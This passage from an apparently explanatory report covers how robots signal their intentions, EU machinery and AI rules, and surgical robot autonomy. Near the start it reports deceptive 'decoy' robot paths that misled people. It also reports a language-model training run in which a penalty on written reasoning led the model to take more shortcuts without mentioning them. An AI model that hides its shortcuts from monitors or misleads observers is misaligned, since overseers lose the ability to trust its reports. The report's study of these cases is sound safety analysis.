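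Dragan compared this decoy strategy with switching between the two goals and with keeping them equally likely for as long as possible. In an online study, 313 people watched a moving disc and guessed where it was going. The decoy path misled them most and left them confident in the wrong answer. In another study, 120 people watched videos of a physical arm, and its decoy path also misled them more than a direct reach did.

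Then 12 people played a game in which they tried to steal whichever bottle the robot was reaching for. The robot reached directly in two practice rounds and used a decoy path in the third. On average, people trusted the robot less afterwards. Five of them thought the misleading movement was unintentional, even though the robot had just beaten them with it, and three of those five explained it by the way the arm worked. An owner would be even less likely to suspect a household robot whose path was misleading by accident.

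Training can make a signal misleading without anyone intending it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a language model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Similarly, if a maker penalised the kitchen arm whenever its light was not green near a glass, the light could show green more often while the grip stayed just as rough.

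### Where motion is harder to separate from action

Supporters of legible motion can reasonably reply that the path is part of the action, whereas software can produce words or switch on a light without moving the arm. If the hand is moving left, anyone with a clear view can see that, whatever the words or light indicate. Motion is therefore the best evidence of what a robot is doing now, and people should generally believe it over a light that contradicts it.

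A robot's movement is weaker evidence of what the robot will do next. The decoy path was a real movement, and it still misled people. A policy that chooses ten movements at a time can also change its target halfway through a reach, without any deception.

Motion is even weaker evidence of why the robot acts. An owner who saw the coffee arm take its longer, lower route would probably conclude that it had learned to keep the cup low. She would be only partly right, because the arm had also learned to accept longer paths, and she might be surprised the next time it took a long route at a normal height.

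The reply is also somewhat weaker when engineers add the legibility separately, as Jacquet Crétides and colleagues do with their style networks. The arm does make the exaggerated swing, but the added network produces it. If that network and the policy responded to different objects, the start of the reach could clearly indicate the wrong object.

### Change the cause and see what follows

Engineers can settle whether a signal is faithful only by intervening, because a signal and an action can agree for unrelated reasons. Foutter and colleagues define faithful reasoning in this way. If someone overwrites the planned manoeuvre "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera image must not lead it back into its lane by another route. For the last step of a plan, z, the condition is

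p(action | do(z = new plan), camera image) = p(action | new plan)

Here "do" means that the engineer changes the plan directly instead of waiting for the model to write a different one. The right-hand side leaves out the image because the plan should already contain everything that matters to the action. Taken literally, this is too strict for a robot arm, which needs the image to find the cup however good the plan is. A more reasonable condition is that the plan determines which cup the arm picks up, and the image is used only to guide the hand to it.

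Engineers have to test a light differently, because covering or rewiring it shouldn't affect the arm. They have to change the internal cause that the light should report. Suppose they think they have found the activity that produces a gentle grip. They present the arm with 100 wine glasses, suppress that activity, and record both the grip and the light. The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

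| Grip became rougher | Light went off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 times | 90 times, in the same trials | The light reports what sets the grip |
| 90 times | 2 times | The light depends on something else, such as a separate glass detector |
| 3 times | 90 times | The light reports activity that hardly affects the grip |
| 3 times | 3 times | The engineers have not found the cause of either |

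In every row, the light and the grip could have agreed perfectly before the engineers intervened. The engineers should also suppress an equally large set of activations chosen at random, because a large enough disturbance anywhere in the network might spoil the grip. They should try small changes as well as large ones, since extreme values can put a network into a state it never reaches in normal use. An owner cannot run this test without access to the model's internals, so the maker or an outside inspector would have to run it and repeat it after each update.

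## What is at stake with home and factory robots

The need for signals arguably depends on how much harm an unexpected movement could do. The greater the possible harm, the more effort a designer should put into warning people, and the more attention she can reasonably ask of them. Few people would pay an engineer to test whether the light on a towel-folding robot accurately reflects its decisions, but most would want that test done on an arm that swings past a worker's head.

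### Five parts of the stakes

The stakes have several parts, which don't always rise and fall together.

| Part of the stakes | A robot in a kitchen | An arm in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| How severe the harm could be | Usually a broken cup, occasionally a scald | Anything from a bruise to a crushed hand |
| Whether anyone can undo it | A misplaced cup, yes; a scald, no | A badly fitted part, usually; an injury, often not |
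| Time to intervene | Seconds, if someone is watching | Often less than a second |
| The user's training | Usually none | The employer can require it |
| Who else is nearby | Children, guests and pets | Coworkers, cleaners and visitors, whom the employer can keep out |

A kitchen robot is usually weaker than a factory arm, and most of its mistakes are easy to fix. The first row is why people tend to think of homes as low-stakes. But the home is worse in the last two rows, and the time available doesn't help if the only person in the room is a three-year-old.

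The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, contains a similar list. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses it to decide which types of machine need stricter checks before sale. The Commission must combine the probability of harm with its severity, considering whether the harm is reversible, how many people it could affect, how often and how long they are exposed, and whether they could avoid or limit it. It considers training only at a later step, when it looks at risks that the maker says training could reduce. If similar serious accidents keep happening anyway, that is a reason to put the machine in the strictest category, so a maker can't dismiss a risk just by telling users to be careful.

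Considering the stakes separately also shows when a signal isn't worth having. Suppose a kitchen robot makes 50 movements a day, and its owner spends two seconds looking at a light before each one, or 100 seconds a day. If the robot puts something in the wrong cupboard twice a week and she needs a minute to find it each time, she loses about 17 seconds a day to its mistakes. Even a light that prevented all of them would take more time than it saved. If the light came on only before the robot lifted a hot pan, once a day, she would spend about two hours looking at it over ten years, which would be worthwhile if it prevented one scald.

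A signal can also prevent an injury only if people have time to act on it. An arm that is 40 centimetres from a child's hand and moving at half a metre per second will arrive in 0.8 seconds. A parent who needs a second to notice a light and hit the stop button will be too late. At 10 centimetres per second, the parent has four seconds. Lower speed also reduces the damage when a robot hits something, so a designer who wants a signal to prevent injuries should probably slow the robot down before deciding details such as the colour of the light.

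### How much surprise a home can take

Some surprise is acceptable in a consumer product, and some is welcome. Pattie Maes limited her software agents to tasks where a mistake does little harm, and laying a table is a similarly low-risk task for a home robot. Learning is worth paying for largely because it lets the robot do things that nobody has shown it. A robot that always laid the table exactly as its owner had shown it would be predictable, but the owner might be pleased if it worked out that soup requires spoons.

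Surprise is more welcome in a robot's results than in its movements. An owner may enjoy finding the flowers in a different vase, but hardly anyone enjoys an arm that swings out at head height for no visible reason. A designer can let the policy choose what to do while setting fixed limits on how fast the robot moves, how hard it pushes and which parts of the room it enters.

The main objection is that nobody trains the people in a home, and a signal that takes practice to read is of little use to someone encountering the robot for the first time. An employer can send workers on a course and keep visitors behind a line on the floor, but a household robot has to deal with whoever comes into the kitchen. The person who set it up and read the instructions may be at work when a grandparent asks it for tea or a child tries to ride on it.

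The study by Sheidlower and colleagues suggested that adults can be too confident even when they have the relevant information. An owner who has watched a robot pick up socks successfully may not recognize that a failure rate tolerable for that task is alarming for carrying a kettle.

Experience doesn't protect people from rare errors either. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 robots, each of which makes 500 movements a day near people, and one such movement in 100 million injures someone. Each robot would injure someone about once every 550 years on average, so its owner would reasonably think it safe, but together the robots would cause about 180 injuries a year. Only the company can see this pattern, so it can't rely on owners to discover the danger through experience.

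If the company also installs a new policy in many homes at once overnight, the people there will wake up with outdated expectations of how their robot will behave. A factory can schedule an update for a quiet shift and brief the workers first. Households could get some of the same benefit if the robot waited for an adult to accept the update, showed which tasks had changed, and did those tasks slowly for the first few days.

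### Factory safeguards that need no understanding

Factories have traditionally avoided the problem by putting a fence between workers and the robot arm. The fence protects a worker whether or not she understands the robot's policy.

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to first remove hazards or reduce them through design, then use guards and protective devices against the risks that remain, and finally inform users of any risks still left. This order is a serious objection to relying on lights and projections for safety, because a signal that only informs people belongs to the last step.

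The rules require that a fixed guard can be opened or removed only with a tool. A movable guard with an interlock must keep the dangerous parts from starting while it is open and stop them if someone opens it. If a person could reach those parts before they stop, the guard must stay locked until the parts have stopped. If a component of a protective device such as a light curtain fails, the machine must stop or be unable to start. The emergency stop button is only a backup because it depends on someone noticing the danger.

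A collaborative arm shares a workspace with people, so it can't stay behind a fence. Its makers limit its speed and force or have it stop when someone comes close. Speed matters a great deal because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed. A 10-kilogram moving arm carries 5 joules at 1 metre per second and about 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed.

For a protective stop, a simple estimate of the distance at which a sensor must react is

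distance = (worker's speed + robot's speed) × time the robot needs to stop

If a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm approaches at 1 metre per second and stopping takes half a second, a sensor that stops the arm must react when the person is at least 1.3 metres away. This distance doesn't depend on what the person expects, but it does depend on the learned policy, which affects the arm's speed. If an update lets the arm move at 2 metres per second, the distance becomes 1.8 metres, and a sensor set for 1.3 metres will react too late. Unless a separate controller enforces the speed limit, a learned change can therefore defeat even a safeguard that doesn't rely on anyone understanding the robot.

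The safeguard also has to be more dependable than the policy it restrains. DGUV Forum (2025), a magazine of the German statutory accident insurers, explains that classical methods can't provide a rigorous safety proof for AI systems. These systems are deterministic, but very small changes in conditions can make their behavior look random from outside. The insurers' association, DGUV, holds that an AI assistance system can support people but can't count as a safety function. A cautious factory would therefore let a learned policy choose the movements and leave stopping the robot to simpler equipment that engineers can fully test.

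Signals are still useful in such a system, mostly because they make the job quicker and less stressful. Suppose an arm stops 60 times a shift because someone has stepped too close, and loses 10 seconds each time. If a floor projection showed workers where the arm was about to go and halved the number of stops, the line would gain five minutes a shift. Frequent needless stops also give people a reason to disable the sensor, so preventing them may indirectly improve safety.

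In the tea experiment, people who recognised the robot's target earlier didn't finish their orders significantly sooner, which suggests that expectations should be modest. They also worked with only one robot for a short time. A factory worker may work around several machines for eight hours, and by the afternoon she could be ignoring a signal she welcomed in the first ten minutes.

### What makers must tell operators from 2027

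The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. Germany's occupational safety institute, BAuA, explains in *The new European Machinery Regulation* that there is no transitional period, so manufacturers will keep placing machines on the market under the old directive until the day before. Shops may still sell machines after the changeover if they lawfully reached the market before it.

The regulation defines machinery roughly as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system that uses something other than human or animal effort. It doesn't use the word "robot", but Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that the definition covers practically every physical robot unless an exclusion applies.

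Section 1.1.6 of Annex III is the rule that applies most directly to signals. It covers machines that are intended to have "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and that operate with some autonomy. Where relevant, makers must adapt these machines to respond to people suitably, for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. The machines must also communicate what they are going to do, and why, in a way operators can understand.

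That makes communication a legal duty, though a fairly loose one. The section covers ergonomics, the fit between a machine and the people who work with it, and lists principles that makers must take into account when reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. Because the duty applies only "where relevant", a maker can argue that a particular machine doesn't need to communicate. Another principle on the list is to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, so a maker shouldn't meet the duty with a screen that someone has to watch all day.

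The duty to explain a machine's plans covers only operators, the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move it. A cleaner who wipes down the arm is an operator, but a worker at the next bench may not be, even if the arm can reach her. If she isn't, the machine must still respond to her suitably but doesn't have to explain its plans to her. Mahler thinks the distinction can make sense, because a supervisor needs more detail than a passer-by and may have a direct connection to the control system. He adds that some settings may need further roles, such as patient or family member.

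A legible reach could do much to show an operator what the robot is about to do, but it can't show her why. A maker who takes the word "why" seriously will therefore need words or a display. The explanation may then have the faults found in robot models whose written reasoning and movements disagree. The section calls for a comprehensible message but contains no test of whether the stated reason actually produced the action, and a false reason can be very easy to understand. An inspector could fairly object that a robot which announces one action and performs another has not communicated its plan. But if the robot does what it announced and gives a false reason, detecting that would take the kind of intervention described earlier.

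### Limits on learning and updates

The regulation also prohibits the control system of a self-evolving machine from making it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The movement limit is fairly easy to enforce, since separate software can compare the arm's position with a boundary and stop it in time. The task limit is harder to enforce because a robot can perform the wrong task within its usual range of movement. In the simulated kitchen, for example, the frozen models opened a drawer that nobody had asked them to open, while the arm stayed well within that range.

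Mahler notes that limits on a robot's task are hard to set in practice, because the user often decides what the robot does and where, and changes her mind, while a software update or a new hand may require wider limits. He expects technical standards to settle how makers should handle this. A foundation model makes the problem harder, because its maker may want to define the task as anything a person can ask for, which would exclude almost nothing. A useful definition would have to list actions the robot may take, or at least some it must never take, such as lifting anything above a person.

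Other rules deal with changes more directly:

- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this includes the learning phase.
- The machine must not start unexpectedly.
- People must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at any time to keep it safe.
- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easy to get at.
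- It must keep a log of the safety software versions installed after sale for five years.

The models in the kitchen experiment could not have satisfied the second rule on their own, so a manufacturer would need a separate control that blocks movement until someone deliberately starts the robot. The regulation lets a machine in automatic mode start without intervention, but only if this causes no hazard.

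The software rule would help with silent updates, because a factory could read the version from the machine and notice that it had changed. Customers of some hosted AI models can't do this. But the factory couldn't tell from the version number which movements were different, and it might not see an update at all if the maker considered the updated part irrelevant to safety.

Before they sell a machine, makers must also assess the hazards they can foresee from its intended evolution. The regulation treats a later change as a "substantial modification" only if the maker did not foresee or plan it, it creates or increases a danger, and it requires certain new protective measures. This definition sensibly rewards planning by excluding planned updates, but the side effects of a single push on the coffee arm show how hard planning can be.

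### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Many of these duties depend on the term "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation never defines. Everyone agrees that it covers a robot that keeps changing its own parameters at work. The dispute is over whether it also covers a robot whose model is frozen.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the law's categories for learned safety functions include frozen models. It reads the law as covering systems with the capacity to adapt, whenever the learning took place. A frozen neural network still responds to new patterns in ways nobody wrote down. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so a broad reading would bring it business. Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026) states that fully trained AI falls outside these categories, and cites recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of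 the law. Metalltechnische Industrie represents Austrian metalworking and machine companies, which would have to pay for the assessments.

The wording favours the narrow reading, because "self-evolving" is an odd description of something that has stopped changing. The rule on risk assessment also refers to evolution that the maker can foresee when it places the machine on the market, which suggests change after that date. But the broad reading fits the purpose of the rules better. Mahler quotes recital 54, which justifies strictness by pointing to "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen model can have all four.

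A robot arm might run a frozen policy and use a frozen camera model to stop when a person comes near. That person's safety depends on whether the arm stops.

| Rule | If frozen models count | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the camera model | An outside body must do it | The maker may be able to do it alone if official standards cover everything relevant |
| Telling operators what the arm will do and why | Required where relevant | This duty doesn't apply |
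| Limit to a defined task and movement space | Required | This limit doesn't apply |
| Record of safety decisions, kept for a year | Required | This duty doesn't apply |

The first row concerns machine learning that performs a safety function. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists such functions among six categories for which a third party must assess conformity. The assessor examines only the learned safety system, so the check would cover the camera model that stops the arm near a person but not the policy for carrying the coffee.

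A worker who walks up to a robot arm 50 times a day makes 11,000 approaches in a year of 220 working days. Even a camera model that misses only one approach in 10,000 would miss her about once a year.

The other rows matter more for signals. If the narrow reading prevails, a maker could put a large frozen model in a factory arm, replace it every month, and argue that the machine never evolves itself because the company makes the changes. The worker would face a new policy each month, and the duty meant to help her understand it wouldn't apply. The wording also varies slightly between "behaviour or logic" and "behaviour using machine learning approaches", so a court might not interpret every row the same way. The best solution would be to attach the communication duty to any learned policy whose behaviour operators can't reasonably be expected to predict, since it makes little difference to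 them whether its parameters change at night or in the middle of a shift.

Official guidance could settle much of this, but it is late. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an expert group approved four draft chapters on 5 November 2026. They cover cybersecurity and control systems, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. In October, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The finished guide also won't be legally binding, so makers may have to design machines for January 2027 without knowing which interpretation the authorities will adopt.

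### The change to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act used to matter almost as much. Its "high-risk" category has demanding requirements on data, records, human oversight and quality management. As first passed, the Act would have applied these directly to many learned safety functions in machinery, so a robot maker would have had to satisfy two sets of rules for one camera model.

During negotiations over a package of amendments in 2026, the European Parliament wanted to exempt AI in all regulated products. Parliament argued that these products were already heavily regulated and that another layer would duplicate costs, as Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. The dispute nearly caused the whole package to fail. Negotiators reached a compromise on machinery, which KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes as a late and long-contested amendment.

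Since 27 July 2026, the main high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act have no longer applied directly to AI safety functions in machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, in principle, makers won't need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. Other parts of the AI Act can still apply to robots. IBF Solutions notes that an AI system in a machine may count as high-risk because of its intended use, under a separate list in the Act.

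Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the change leaves workers in limbo for two years. It describes a forklift whose AI should brake when it detects an imminent collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the AI doesn't recognise her, and the driver brakes just in time. He gets no explanation of why the system failed, and there is no record from which he or a safety representative could find out.

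The complaint about timing is only partly fair, because the same package postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, such as lifts, to the same date in August 2028. But the rules for lifts already exist and will start automatically, whereas those for machinery depend on the Commission writing them in time and making them as strong as the originals. Makers can use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but the first to gain official recognition, in October 2026, covers quality management and doesn't specify how a forklift should show that it has failed to see a person.

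The complaint about records is stronger. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to record data on safety decisions and keep the data for a year, but only to prove compliance to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, so it gives the driver no right to see them. If the braking system is a frozen model and the narrow reading is correct, the duty to record doesn't apply.

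A signal might have helped the driver before the event. If a display marked each person the system had detected, he could have noticed that his colleague wasn't marked. But he would have had to look at the display when he was better off watching the boxes. A sound for each detected person would leave his eyes free, but in a busy warehouse it might play constantly.

### Household robots outside the rules

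The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, apart from electrically operated furniture, if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner easily fits that description. A robot with arms that cooks, tidies and helps someone out of a chair is harder to classify, and the regulation's definitions don't include "household appliance". If the exclusion covers such a robot, section 1.1.6 does not require its maker to have it explain its plans.

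The AI Act may not fill the gap. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), which predates the change for machinery, sets out two conditions that AI in a regulated product must meet to count as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component or a regulated product itself, and the law on that product must require a third-party assessment. Consumer products aren't exempt, but under the draft most smart home appliances would probably fall outside the category because a failure would only be inconvenient.

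In the Commission's examples, a thermostat that learns a family's routine isn't a safety component, because at worst it can leave them cold or with a larger bill. Software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently may be one, even though its purpose is to save energy, if a fault could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. According to a footnote, door locks, thermostats and child locks may also qualify, particularly where children or vulnerable people are likely to use them.

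By that reasoning, the policy of a strong home robot should count as a safety component, since a bad movement could injure someone. The second condition is harder to meet, because the draft notes that makers of radio equipment can assess its safety themselves, without an outside body. A connected home robot covered only by those rules would probably not be classed as high-risk, even if it could seriously injure a child.

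The maker of a robot sold as a household appliance would still have to meet the ordinary safety rules for such products, and could choose to follow the machinery rules as well. But the law would require less communication in homes, where people have had less training. If the communication duty covers an arm's policy, an arm sold to a bakery will have to communicate to the baker what it is about to do and why, while the same arm sold for a family kitchen would not have to, even when reaching past a toddler.

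## What is at stake with surgical robots

A patient under anaesthetic can't pull back from a moving robot arm. In minimally invasive surgery, the instruments and a camera called an endoscope enter the body through narrow tubes. The surgeon works from the camera image, and when she operates through a robot, she often can't feel the tissue she is pulling or cutting. A cut through an artery or a bile duct can't be undone, though the surgeon may be able to repair the damage.

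The surgeon also has very little time to intervene. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a robot to remove the appendix from live rabbits. They limited its instruments to 50 millimetres per second, less than half the speed that surgeons' hands sometimes reached in the same operation. Even at that limit, an instrument will travel 5 centimetres if the surgeon takes a second to notice a wrong movement and stop it.

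An operating theatre is in some ways easier to design for than a kitchen. A hospital, like a factory, can control who is in the room and require training, so it is reasonable to use a signal that takes practice to read. But a signal that gives only a moment's warning may come too late.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

In most "robotic surgery", the robot makes no decisions. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, sorted 49 robots by how much each one decides and does for itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared all of them for sale or for expanded uses between 2015 and 2023.

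| Level | What the robot does | Example | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves as the surgeon steers it | da Vinci, which repeats the surgeon's hand movements inside the body | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for one patient and carries it out under supervision | TSolution One, which mills bone for a new knee or hip | 3 |
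| 4. High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with little intervention | None | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without a human | None | 0 |

In 2026, surgical robots still depended almost entirely on a surgeon's steering, according to *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That July, the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) reported that humanoid robots had removed a pig's gallbladder, but surgeons steered them throughout.

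Specialists disagree about which level some machines belong at. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) put bone milling at level 4, along with the lasers that reshape the eye, because the machine removes the tissue once the surgeon has approved the settings. They put pacemakers at level 5 "in all but name", since a pacemaker senses and acts for years with no doctor involved.

The levels describe who moves the instrument, not how easily the surgeon can predict its movement. A bone-milling robot follows a plan that the surgeon has checked, on a bone that keeps its shape. Gumbs and colleagues note that this autonomy is programmed, not learned. A learned policy that performs one short step on soft tissue does less on its own but may be much harder to anticipate. Only two of the 49 robots had machine learning features in their FDA submissions, although the makers of three others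 advertised such features. Lee, Baker and colleagues warn that the risk depends on the procedure, so a hospital can't judge how dangerous a robot is from its level alone.

### A learned policy that removes gallbladders

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed the best-known learned policy for surgery, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere. It performs one part of a gallbladder removal, closing two tubes with clips and cutting them. It runs on a da Vinci robot, which a surgeon normally steers.

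SRT-H has two parts. Every three seconds, a planner takes the five latest endoscope images and outputs the next task in ordinary words, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also assesses whether something has gone wrong and, if so, outputs a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second part, a policy, receives the camera images and either the task or the correction, never both, and produces about two seconds of movement.

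The team recorded about 18,000 short demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders taken from pigs. In some, the demonstrator first missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers on purpose, then showed how to recover, according to the project's website, also titled *SRT-H* (2025). SRT-H used this training in its tests. For example, when the clip applier was about to close on both tubes at once, the planner redirected it to one.

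SRT-H completed the procedure on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had seen in training. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but chose the right correction only 70% of the time. Frequent replanning probably helps, because the planner can replace a poor correction three seconds later. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

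Eight successes in a row are limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that succeeded on only 70% of gallbladders would still achieve this about 6% of the time. The procedure has 17 steps, and a robot that got each step right 98% of the time would finish all 17 only about 71% of the time. The organs were also outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with the pig's breathing. SRT-H did still perform well when the researchers used red dye as a substitute for blood, even though its training hadn't included the dye.

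A person can correct SRT-H by speaking to it, because its two parts communicate in words. Spoken correction suits slow positioning, such as moving a gripper slightly to the left before it grasps, but it is less useful once the blades are closing.

The planner's words are also a promising signal for the surgeon, because they go into the policy that moves the instruments and can influence the movement. But that policy also receives the camera images and could rely on those instead. In one household-task model, the written reasoning had little effect on the gripper. An engineer could test whether the words affect the movement by changing "left tube" to "right tube" in the instruction and seeing where the clip goes.

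The best time to show the surgeon these words may be when SRT-H already pauses for a person to load clips or swap the clip applier for the cutter. If the screen marked the intended spot then and the robot waited for her approval, she would have as long as she needed to catch a mistake that she could not catch in the last fifth of a second.

### From removed organs to live animals

The 2026 rabbit experiment by a group in Seoul went further in one respect, because the animals were alive and the policy controlled an electric current that cuts tissue. Surgeons first operated by hand with ordinary instruments, and small motion sensors on the instruments recorded their movements. The researchers trained the policy on 849 of these recordings, from four rabbits, and tested it on four others.

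The system completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, in 15 to 34 seconds each, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a separate controller stopped one arm at the start because its joints were badly positioned, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four survived the week of observation.

The surgeon still had to press a key to tell the policy when to approach, lift and cut. The policy's input covers only the last fifth of a second, which is too short to show how far the operation has got. Software was supposed to identify the current phase from the video, but with the endoscope used on the live animals, it matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time. The key presses make the robot less autonomous but also easier to anticipate, since it doesn't move on to cutting until she signals.

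Yee and colleagues also added simpler safeguards that don't require anyone to understand the policy. The current could flow only if the policy gave a strong enough signal for it twice in a row, the cutting instrument's jaws were closed, and the surgeon had armed the system and released a lock.

Nelson and colleagues tested a more general model, GR00T-H, which NVIDIA and its partners trained on recordings from many surgical robots. They tested it on pork belly, with ten attempts at each of the 29 separate steps of placing and tying a stitch, and it succeeded in 64% of attempts. It tied knots perfectly but completed the two thread-cutting steps only 20% and 30% of the time. If those chances are independent, it would get both cuts right about 6% of the time. The researchers add that it has no way to detect torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves, so it could not warn anyone about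 them.

### What a surgeon can feel

A surgical robot with force feedback measures how hard an instrument presses on tissue and pushes back on the surgeon's hand controls to match. Most surgical robots lacked this feature in 2020, when Miller, Braun and colleagues tested an experimental system with novices (*Impact of haptic feedback on applied intracorporeal forces*). The da Vinci 5, launched in 2024, offers force feedback with a choice of strengths.

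In *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery* (2024), Servais, Rashidi and colleagues randomly assigned 29 surgeons with little robotic experience to stitch with force feedback (15) or without it (14). The surgeons worked on pig bladder and pig aorta over four rounds, and the feedback improved their suturing. Beginners may have more to gain from feedback than experts. Some of the researchers worked for Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci.

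Records from real operations point the same way. *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* covers 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons in the United States.

| Feedback setting | Median force (newtons) |
|---|---|
| Off | 1.79 |
| Low | 1.67 |
| Medium | 1.45 |
| High | 1.32 |

The force was 26% lower on the highest setting than with feedback off, and surgeons spent less of their time pressing with more than 6.5 newtons. But nobody assigned the settings at random, so gentler surgeons may have preferred stronger feedback. Smaller studies can't settle whether the feedback itself reduced the force. *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology* (Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama, 2026) covers 13 rectal operations by one surgeon, who had the feedback off in only three.

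Force feedback reports on the tissue and reveals nothing about what a robot has learned. A guidance force comes closer to doing that, because software creates it to steer the surgeon's hand. The commonest use is to keep an instrument out of a forbidden zone, such as the area around an artery. A simple version works like a spring:

resisting force = stiffness × distance past the boundary

A boundary with a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre resists an instrument 1 millimetre past it with a force of 2 newtons. That is more than the typical force in the chest operations, so the surgeon should notice it at once.

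### When the force or the picture is wrong

A surgeon can't tell by feel where a force comes from. If tissue pushes back with 1.5 newtons while faulty guidance pulls her towards the wrong spot with 1 newton, she feels only 0.5 newtons and may press harder. A badly calibrated sensor can mislead her in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose it reports only 80% of the true force, and a surgeon on the highest feedback setting presses until she feels the usual 1.32 newtons. She is actually applying 1.65 newtons, which cancels most of the difference in force between the highest setting and no feedback.

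A forbidden zone can also be in the wrong place. Yee and colleagues cite tests in which the best software for locating instruments from video was wrong by 2.6 to 3.0 millimetres with a clear view, and by 5.4 to 12.4 millimetres when something blocked part of the instrument. If the boundary is 3 millimetres in front of an artery and the software is wrong by 6 millimetres, the instrument can reach the artery before the surgeon feels any resistance. She might have moved more cautiously without guidance. Similarly, pedestrians rarely stepped in front of a moving car until a display they had learned to trust lit up by mistake. Sensors on the instrument can be more accurate than video, and those used in the rabbit operations measured depth to within about 1.4 millimetres.

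Designers can reduce the danger by making the two kinds of force feel different, for example with vibration for a boundary and steady pressure for tissue. They can also withdraw guidance when the software is unsure, as the flying robot arm described earlier does.

Overlays on the camera image are easier to check, because the surgeon sees the coloured outline and the tissue together. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* discusses software that marks anatomy in real time, and compares it to a car's lane-keeping system. The software may help a tired surgeon most. But a wrong outline can look as crisp as a correct one, and it may cover the detail that would have revealed the mistake.

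An overlay could also show the robot's planned path. SRT-H generates about two seconds of movement at a time, so the overlay would give at most about two seconds' warning. That may be enough time to stop a slow reach, but not to judge whether the reach is a good idea.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The FDA has a way to let devices that use machine learning improve within limits. Normally a maker must submit a device again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker instead describes future changes in its first application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The agency introduced the term in 2019, and Congress authorized it to approve such plans in 2022, according to MedTech Dive.

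The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025. It asks for three things:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

In draft guidance for medical devices in general, the FDA wanted the plan to cover only a few specific changes that the maker could test, according to the law firm King & Spalding. FDA slides on that draft add that the maker should set the pass mark for each test in advance.

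Moon Surgical's Maestro is a robot with two arms that hold a camera and instruments during an operation. When the surgeon asks, learned software recognises an instrument in the picture and moves the camera to follow it. The FDA (2025) approved two kinds of retraining in its clearance letter. One improves recognition of familiar instruments, including those from other brands, and the other adds a new type, the cautery hook. Each update must pass the same tests as the original software. Surgeons then get a release note and a new manual, and a Moon employee comes to install the update.

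That visit makes a silent update very unlikely. But the tests set a minimum only for overall recognition, so a new version could pass while failing on an instrument that the old one always recognised. A surgeon would then see the camera drift during an operation. A compatibility score in the release note, with a list of the exceptions, would warn her.

Not every surgical robot has a plan. The FDA record for the da Vinci SP, which the agency cleared again in December 2025, lists none. Makers with a plan must still apply again for any change outside it that could significantly affect safety or alter what the device is for.

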